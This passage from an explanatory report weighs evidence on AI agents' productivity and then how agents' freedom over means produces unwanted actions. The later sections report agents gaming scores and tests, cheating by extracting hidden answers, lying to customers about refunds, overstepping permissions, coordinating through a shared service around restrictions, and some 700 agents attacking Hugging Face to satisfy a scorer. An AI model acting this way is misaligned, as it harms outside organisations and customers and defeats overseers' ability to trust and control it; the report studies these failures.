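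This nearly answers where the work goes, but the cause is slightly different from the one at issue here. Most interviewees used programming agents to write their own software, so coding would have become less work for them even if they had been building a fixed workflow. The survey also measured opinion rather than hours spent, because it asked people whether they agreed with statements drawn from the interviews. The finding does fit with *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), based on interviews with 19 practitioners who develop products with language models, which describes evaluation as a key bottleneck.

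### The pitfalls of 1998

Developers had similar trouble long before language models. *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1998) lists common mistakes under seven headings, from politics and management to implementation. Wooldridge and Jennings based the list on a decade of building systems of several interacting agents and admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. Several entries have close counterparts in the recent studies.

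| Pitfall in 1998 | Recent counterpart |
|---|---|
| Taking a prototype for a system that is robust enough to use | Core technical performance, including reliability, is the difficulty that respondents to Pan and colleagues most often ranked first |
| Forgetting that an agent is software and neglecting requirements, design and testing | Lyu and colleagues find requirements work more visible and evaluation more central |
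| Using too much AI instead of starting with the minimum | 16 of the 20 teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues keep to a preset structure |
| Spending the budget on infrastructure | 17 of those 20 teams wrote their own harness |
| Having so many agents that only repeated runs reveal what they will do | A single agent built on a language model already needs repeated runs |

Infrastructure work has changed more than it seems from its row in the table. Wooldridge and Jennings saw projects use up their time and enthusiasm on software for passing messages between agents, and they advised against designing a new agent architecture, which could take years. Today's teams often write their own harness because the basic loop is short, and two of them dropped a ready-made framework before going into production.

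Another kind of work has largely disappeared, because language models come with general abilities that developers in 1998 had to program. The shop only has to test how reliably the model can use them, for instance to identify which lamp a customer means in an angry email in Portuguese, and this is probably less work than programming those abilities.

### Do better models and shared harnesses shrink the work?

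The extra work may be temporary. Anthropic's engineers have already removed context resets and sprints that newer models no longer needed. Their application-building harness also included an evaluator, which at first found real faults and then approved the work anyway. The engineer spent several rounds reading its logs and correcting its instructions before its verdicts were reasonable. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks that the model already handled well alone, although it still helped with harder ones.

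Agents can also do some of the preparation. Anthropic had Claude analyse records of test runs and rewrite the tools accordingly. On tasks kept out of the tuning, the rewritten tools produced better results than the ones its researchers had written. Anthropic also offers a hosted harness, so a customer doesn't have to write the loop. But such shared software can make debugging harder, because, as Anthropic warned in 2024, frameworks can hide the prompts and responses a developer needs to see.

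Existing tests reduce the work of making later changes. According to Anthropic, teams that have them can move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. This is Anthropic's impression of its own customers, but it is plausible, because teams can rerun their test cases on the new model even when the old results are no longer useful.

Showing a failure rate below 0.1% still takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, however good the model is. A better model is more likely to get through them all. Cheaper models and automatic graders reduce the price of each run, provided someone has checked the graders against human judgement.

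A shop that receives only ten well-understood kinds of request may therefore spend more on testing an agent than it would have on writing the rules.

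## How large are the gains in practice?

A shop that pays for all this testing will want to know what it gets in return, and the answer depends on what it measures. An agent may send three times as many emails as the employees did, but if most of those emails ask for photographs that nobody needs, the shop has gained little. Four measures are easy to confuse.

| Measure | At the shop | In software development |
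|---|---|---|
| Activity | Emails sent | Lines of code, pull requests |
| Finished output | Refund cases closed | Versions released to users |
| Quality | Cases decided correctly | Few faults, and few changes that someone later has to undo |
| Value | Money saved, customers kept | What users and companies gain from the software |

A gain in one row doesn't guarantee a gain in the next. Most of the detailed evidence comes from programming, where developers adopted agents early and their tools record every change.

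### How much more code do developers produce?

Wide use of AI doesn't necessarily mean a large gain. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect AI-written code in the work of 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' quarterly output of code by only 3.6%. The study first appeared in June 2025, a few months after the first widely used programming agents.

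Later figures are much higher. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

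AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then removed the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while those coworkers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the coworkers' by 1.1, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.36.

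He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplies developers' output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with continued use. The later gain is less certain because productive developers also use AI more. The estimate also depends on the method. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the basic model gives a gain of 42%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods underestimate a gain that grows with use. The evidence that output rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for the size of the increase.

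Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the doubling target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But conditions were unusually favourable. The company set no limit on AI tool spending, and its monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The gain was also concentrated in newer code. It was 44% in repositories created in 2022 or later, but only about 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

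Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier checks the agent's actions, replacing the permission prompts that ask users to approve an action before the agent takes it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that business customers who use this mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could well have that effect, but Anthropic doesn't describe a comparison group, and people who choose the automatic mode may be the ones who already give agents the most work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were far more productive than their coworkers even before they used it, so a simple comparison of users with non-users would have attributed that difference to AI.

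### Where the gain is lost between code and product

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the gain at each stage from the first line of code to the finished product. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft's data on who used which tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the increase in each kind of output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

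| Stage | Autocomplete | Agent that works alongside the developer | Agent that works alone on an assigned task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

Adding up each row gives the cumulative effect of using all three tools, which is about 180% for commits and about 30% for releases. Comparing these figures, as commentators often do, is slightly unfair because the 30% comes entirely from two of the tools. Agents that work alone, the third tool, can't publish a release, so Demirer and colleagues estimated no effect on releases for them. For the other two tools, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

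People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make any tool seem to increase output. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a popular programming tool without AI. Commits jumped at first but settled at 23% above the earlier level, well below the 109% increase for agents that work alongside the developer. The release figures, however, cover only developers who had already published a release shortly before adopting an AI tool, so they exclude anyone whom AI helped to publish for the first time.

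The gain shrinks because people still do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. Someone has to review the changes, fit them together, test the result and decide when it is ready. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a standard economic model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the previous stage with human effort. Their model has two parameters. One is the weight of the arriving work, which they estimate at 0.75. The other is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means not easily at all. With these values, the output of a stage is:

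output = (0.75 × a⁻³ + 0.25 × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here a is the amount of work arriving at a stage and h is human effort, both relative to their levels before AI. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so a is 3.28. If people work as much as before, h is 1 and the output is about 1.54, or 54% more files (the measured increase was 51%). Using 1.54 as the input to the next stage gives 30% more commits, and after three further stages the increase is only 9% more releases.

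If a tool could write unlimited code, the first term would disappear and the output of the first stage would be 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59. Releases would still rise by only about 9%. In this model, once a tool has tripled the amount of code, writing more barely increases releases unless the later stages also speed up.

The close match with the measured figures doesn't independently confirm the model, because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit the autocomplete data. They also call the model highly stylised. Agents that work alongside developers did better in the middle stages than it predicts, probably because they do more than write code, such as opening pull requests. The losses may therefore shrink as agents take over more of the later work. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, reports that Demirer advises companies to move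 people to that later work in the meantime.

### From slower to probably faster

In the best-known experiment on AI and programming, AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, as the blogger Dubach recounts.

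This result is now mainly of historical interest. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced working time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR considers its new figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, the kind of task with the largest gain. Working time also became hard to measure because people did other things while their agents ran.

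*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses the data and estimates that AI made developers 6% faster overall and 12% faster on tasks where they had expected a substantial benefit. The reanalysis can't correct for the held-back tasks, which aren't in the data. METR thinks AI likely speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did in early 2025, but its experiment can't establish by how much.

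### A year's work in eleven days

Much larger gains are possible on some tasks. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, one of the main languages of the web. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. The language Rust detects many of these mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust. In May 2026, he did it in 11 days with a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5.

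Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with the model how to translate typical pieces of code, which produced a written guide. After a trial with three files, he had up to 64 agents at a time work on all 1,448. One agent translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but the code didn't work yet. The agents then fixed about 16,000 errors reported by Rust's compiler and worked through Bun's tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

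Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code interfered with each other's unfinished changes. Later, when Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, the agents put empty placeholders in place of functions that caused errors. He corrected such problems by changing the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, and he spent most of the 11 days monitoring their work.

Several things made the task suitable:

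- The old program already did what the new one had to do, so nobody needed to decide what to build.
- Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on the Rust version too. They contained about a million individual checks.
- The compiler produced a list of errors that Sumner could divide among many agents.
- The team could keep using the old version until the new one passed its tests.
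- Sumner knew the program well and had already translated a large piece of software by hand.

He also fixed the order of the main phases but let the agents choose how to do the work within each one, so the project was partly a workflow.

The port was a finished product. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used it since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own copy. Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise hardly any users noticed a change at first. The main benefit would be fewer crashes and leaks in future. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody timed a human team on the same job. The case is good evidence of what one expert can do with agents under excellent conditions, but most programming tasks don't start with a working version of the program and a million checks.

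### Is the extra code any good?

At the company with the doubling target, the usual signs of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes didn't rise. Soon after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, although this is a rough test.

But a merge is a sign of quality only if someone has reviewed the code. Pull requests at the company tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment written by a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of this work. A stable merge rate could therefore mean that the code was as good as before, or that getting code accepted had become easier.

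The company isn't unusual in this respect. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request, including those with no sign of AI use.

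Quick acceptance isn't good evidence of quality either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, possibly because the agents had narrower tasks. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging.

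A sudden drop in quality would probably have led to more reversals, so He and colleagues' data are evidence against one. Slower damage is harder to detect because code can work today and still be difficult to change in two years. Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite disagree about whether AI makes this problem worse.

### Do users and companies benefit?

Demirer and colleagues looked in four large software marketplaces for signs that agents have increased both the release and the use of software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. They estimated use by counting the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months. That total stayed roughly flat, while the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Google's app store and the Chrome extension store also had more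 new products but no more downloads of them. New releases hardly changed on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or there are just too many for people to discover. Ratings and downloads are also an imperfect measure of value. The data cover only about a year of widespread agent use and leave out software that companies write for themselves. If our shop's developer used a programming agent to improve the refund system, the shop might save money, but the savings wouldn't appear in app store data.

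Another approach is to ask the people who use the tools. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. According to the investor network Angels Den, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and only about 2% of the people METR had emailed took part. METR's *Featured Research* warns that there are reasons to doubt even the lower figure. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought they were working faster when they had actually slowed down.

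Value can rise less than speed for two reasons. First, AI may speed up only part of someone's work. If it makes a third of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes 70% of the original time, a 1.43-fold speedup. Second, people take on different tasks when AI makes those tasks quicker. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that might have taken a week by hand. She wouldn't have built it without AI, so it would be wrong to count the whole week as a gain. METR (2026) also used records from seven of its own staff to estimate that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

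Companies also have to subtract costs from these gains. At the company with the doubling target, Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, not counting the engineers' time. He and colleagues' data are not enough to determine whether the additional pull requests earned more than they cost.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

There is less evidence outside programming, and much of it is about older tools. Demirer and colleagues cite studies of customer support, law, consulting and writing, and report that most research on AI and productivity has found gains of 15% to 50%. Most of these estimates come from studies of autocomplete and chatbots. Less experienced workers gained the most in customer support and writing, as He and colleagues note in their review, while performance fell on tasks that the models did badly.

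These results are encouraging for the shop, but they don't directly apply to a refund agent. A chatbot can save an employee time on a reply while the employee still decides what to refund. An agent also saves the time spent on that decision, but the shop pays for any wrong refund the employee would have prevented.

Book publishing has seen a surge in new products similar to the one in the app stores. Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. Readers may still have benefited, because many niche books can together provide a substantial gain even if each has few readers. Demirer and colleagues looked for a similar gain from niche apps and didn't find one.

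### Can people who don't program share the gain?

A programming agent could be especially useful to someone who can't program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic used a model to infer the user's occupation from each transcript and judge whether the session had succeeded. It counted a success as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

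In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Including partial successes, the rates were 89% and 88%. Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. Users whom the model rated as novices at their task had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can be rated an expert.

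Part of this difference may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Anthropic judged expertise partly by what users asked the agent to check, and success partly by whether tests passed, so a user who asks for tests is more likely to do well on both. People also choose their own tasks, and an engineer may bring harder ones than a lawyer. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and estimated value to reduce this problem, but that can't remove it completely.

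Findings differ on who gains most. Daniotti and colleagues found that experienced programmers got nearly all the benefit, while He and colleagues found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Managers at their company had the largest increase, about 86%, perhaps because AI let people who had written little code contribute again. Daniotti and colleagues' data are older, so agents may have spread the gain more widely since.

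A success rate also doesn't measure how much each user gains. If an engineer and a lawyer each get a working script, the engineer has saved perhaps an afternoon, while the lawyer has something she couldn't have made herself. She may have gained more if she goes on to use it, but Anthropic had no way to observe whether users did.

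## How does freedom over the means lead to actions nobody wanted?

An agent saves work only if it reaches its goal in a way its principal can accept. Suppose the shop returns from a holiday to 400 open refund requests. Half of them are justified, and the average claim is $40. The shop lets the agent edit the case records and tells it to clear the queue by evening. These are four of the plans open to the agent:

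| Plan | Open cases in the evening | Refunds paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every request and ask for photographs where necessary | About 60, because some customers haven't replied | About $6,800 | The shop gets the decisions it wanted, some of them late |
| Refund everyone | 0 | $16,000 | Half the money goes to customers without a valid claim |
| Close every case unread | 0 | $0 | About 200 customers don't get money the shop owes them |
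| Mark every case as settled in the records | 0 | $0 | The same customers lose out, and the records are false |

The only plan the shop would approve does worst when plans are judged by the number of open cases. The shop didn't mention reading the requests because an employee would take that for granted.

The freedom that let AlphaGo find move 37 also makes the last three plans possible. The developer has to rule them out in the instructions or the harness, or rely on the model's judgement.

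An agent is more likely to choose a bad plan when the measure of success doesn't reward care, because a shortcut then scores as well as careful work and takes fewer steps. A bad plan is also more likely when no acceptable plan reaches the goal. The shop's queue can't honestly be emptied by evening, so an agent that keeps trying to empty it has only bad plans left. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls unsanctioned actions by AI systems "genie behavior", presumably after the genies in stories who grant a wish exactly as it was worded.

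Unwanted actions can come about in at least four ways, even if no outsider has planted hostile instructions:

- **Missing constraint:** the agent does the task but damages something the goal didn't mention, which researchers call a side effect. The refund agent might delete old orders to speed up its searches, although the accountant needs them.
- **Specification gaming:** the agent meets the stated goal or measure in a way that defeats its purpose, for instance by closing cases unread.
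- **Harmful combination:** several steps are harmless individually but cause harm together.
- **Accumulated error:** the agent follows a sensible plan but makes small mistakes, and a long task gives it many chances to make one that matters.

### Missing constraints

Anthropic describes three actions inside the company that Claude Code's automatic check stopped. In one, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to shut down about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

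In both the report and the billing request, the action would have achieved what the user literally wanted. A public site makes a report available just as an internal drive does, and full control includes the ability to read. The user had implied a limit by naming an internal drive, but once the drive failed, Claude had no instruction to keep the report private.

Anthropic chose these examples to promote the automatic check, so they don't show how often such things happen. It also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves, and in 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Deleting rows from a live database is an example of the least damage that counted as serious. A model graded the sessions. Flagged sessions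 are surely worse than average, so the rate in all sessions is probably much lower. But the figures come from real users at work, so they are useful alongside the more dramatic results from tests.

### Gamed measures

Specification gaming is older than language models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. When a system games its specification to get a reward in training or a score in a test, researchers often call it reward hacking.

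A simulated vending machine business is a closer parallel to the shop. The agent runs the business for a simulated year, dealing with suppliers, prices and customers who demand refunds, and is scored only on its final money balance, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the agent was simply told to maximise that balance. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,017, while second-placed Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,478. But Inc. reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the test, found that Opus 4.6 had colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds, in one case offering a customer $3.50 and then reconsidering.

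The newer Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Every unpaid refund raises the balance, and because the score stops at the end of the year, customers who stayed away the following year would not lower the score.

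Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since Andon Labs asked for the highest balance and got it. But a real shop owner who gave the same instruction would expect honesty without asking for it, so she would not want this result. The customers were also simulated, and a model may act more ruthlessly in a business game than in a real business.

Gaming also makes it harder to measure what agents can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find its 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long an agent can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

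GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tests. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
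|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far longer than any task in the test. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness, although it thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate.

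To a company choosing an agent, this model would look more than twenty times as capable under a score that counts only results as under one that also takes the method into account.

### Harmless steps that add up

Suppose a refund agent is waiting for a photograph and writes "One lamp broken, refund $45" in the customer's record as a reminder. The next day, a different run of the agent opens the record, mistakes the reminder for a decision and pays the refund. Writing the note and consulting the record are both sensible actions. A limit on single payments wouldn't prevent this, because $45 is an ordinary amount.

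OpenAI found something similar during training. An agent would leave a note or file in an outside system, usually to supplement its own memory. Other agents noticed the file and worked out that they could use the system to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In May 2026, for instance, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note asking others to upload it. According to OpenAI's technical report, a message board grew out of notes like this. The agents posted them with a shared password that OpenAI had given them for installing software, so they didn't need to break into anything.

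This example only partly shows how harmless steps can combine to cause harm, because the agents later used the board to share ways around OpenAI's restrictions, which wasn't harmless on its own. Clear cases in which every step was harmless are harder to find, perhaps because nobody has a reason to investigate harmless steps.

### Errors that accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 steps right in a row.

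| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that works ten times as long therefore needs roughly a tenth of the error rate to be equally dependable.

The calculation makes two assumptions that rarely hold exactly. One is that errors are independent. If half of all tasks are easy and have no errors, and the other half are hard and have 98% success per step, the average is still 99%, but 57% of the 100-step runs now succeed, because the errors are concentrated in the hard tasks. Within a run, one error can also cause others. If the refund agent misreads the order number at the start, it may check the wrong parcel, apply the wrong deadline and write to the wrong person.

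The other assumption is that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do damage, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired mistake rises from 37% to 90%. Recovery is much easier in some tasks than in others, since an agent can rerun a failed test but can't take back an email.

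The same reasoning applies to time horizons. METR also uses an 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/h). Setting this to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h. A 50% horizon of 11.3 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. The 80% and 99% figures are not METR's measurements, and real tasks don't have a constant risk of failure. But they suggest that the shop can learn little from a 50% horizon of many hours about work where it can tolerate one mistake in a hundred.

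### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case began in July 2026 with a routine test, when OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym to learn how capable they were at cyberattacks and which safeguards they needed. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no access to the open internet. They ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, because these would have hidden what the models could do.

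Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and worked at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. This was far too much to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

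Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave each other messages through a shared service for installing software, and about 1,200 agents eventually did. Within hours they could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool or alter the scorer.

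Agents that had reached the internet found Hugging Face users' credentials there, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 agents attacked the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. It later paused some of its training.

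The two investigations differ slightly on the motive. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their efforts to satisfy the scorer. According to both, the agents wanted a passing score on the task OpenAI had set. Both explanations rely largely on the agents' written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

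The agents gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the flag. They could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then added, "Yet goal solution." Another stopped because its task didn't cover real systems, but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. Some refused to take part.

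### Similar actions in other tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. The actions occurred in only ten runs, and most were part of one long effort by a single agent. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

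In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools, so the agent hadn't escaped from its sandbox.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into a third company but stopped once it identified the target as real.

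These cases are rare among the companies' tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then searched about 481 million records without finding any others of similar or greater severity.

### Was freedom over the means the cause?

All these incidents required freedom over the means. A program that could only try a fixed list of steps would never have looked for Hugging Face users' credentials or invented a person to pressure a maintainer. But it would also have been useless for these tests, which measure whether an agent can find a way in that nobody has shown it.

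But freedom alone doesn't explain the incidents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the main message board. At AISI, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds, though their agents had the same freedom. Three other causes help explain the difference.

Misconfiguration is the best-supported explanation. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. At AISI, faulty instructions led some agents to conclude that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. They were in the same position as a refund agent that has to empty the queue by evening. But AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so faulty tasks can't be the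 whole explanation.

Training incentives probably contributed, but the evidence is weaker. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that helped produce the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Training had rewarded the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this reward may have made the model more likely to cheat in July. Anthropic looked for a similar source of Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single root cause.

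Training incentives and freedom over the means partly overlap. A reward that depends only on the result leaves the method as open as the shop's instruction to clear the queue did, and it reinforces any method that works. OpenAI is extending its use of graders that also assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken.

Weak isolation largely determined who was harmed. Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and the same is probably true of the Hugging Face incident. But better isolation wouldn't have stopped the agents from trying, and the attempts are worrying if a company plans to use similar agents in its live systems. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the incident equally a failure of security and of alignment, meaning that the models didn't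 act as their developers intended.

One of OpenAI's later experiments suggests that an agent can become much safer while keeping some of its freedom. OpenAI found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT, even though it still chose its own steps. This is OpenAI's own result on one test, and it doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the harness.

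So agents' freedom to choose their own methods made the attack possible. Faulty tasks, and probably training, made them more likely to misuse that freedom, and weak isolation let the damage reach other companies.

### Do stronger models infer the limits?

A common reply is that this problem is temporary. People give each other vague instructions every day, and a capable model should understand, as a good employee does, that clearing the queue doesn't mean closing cases unread. AISI had relied on that kind of understanding to some extent. It didn't tell its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction.

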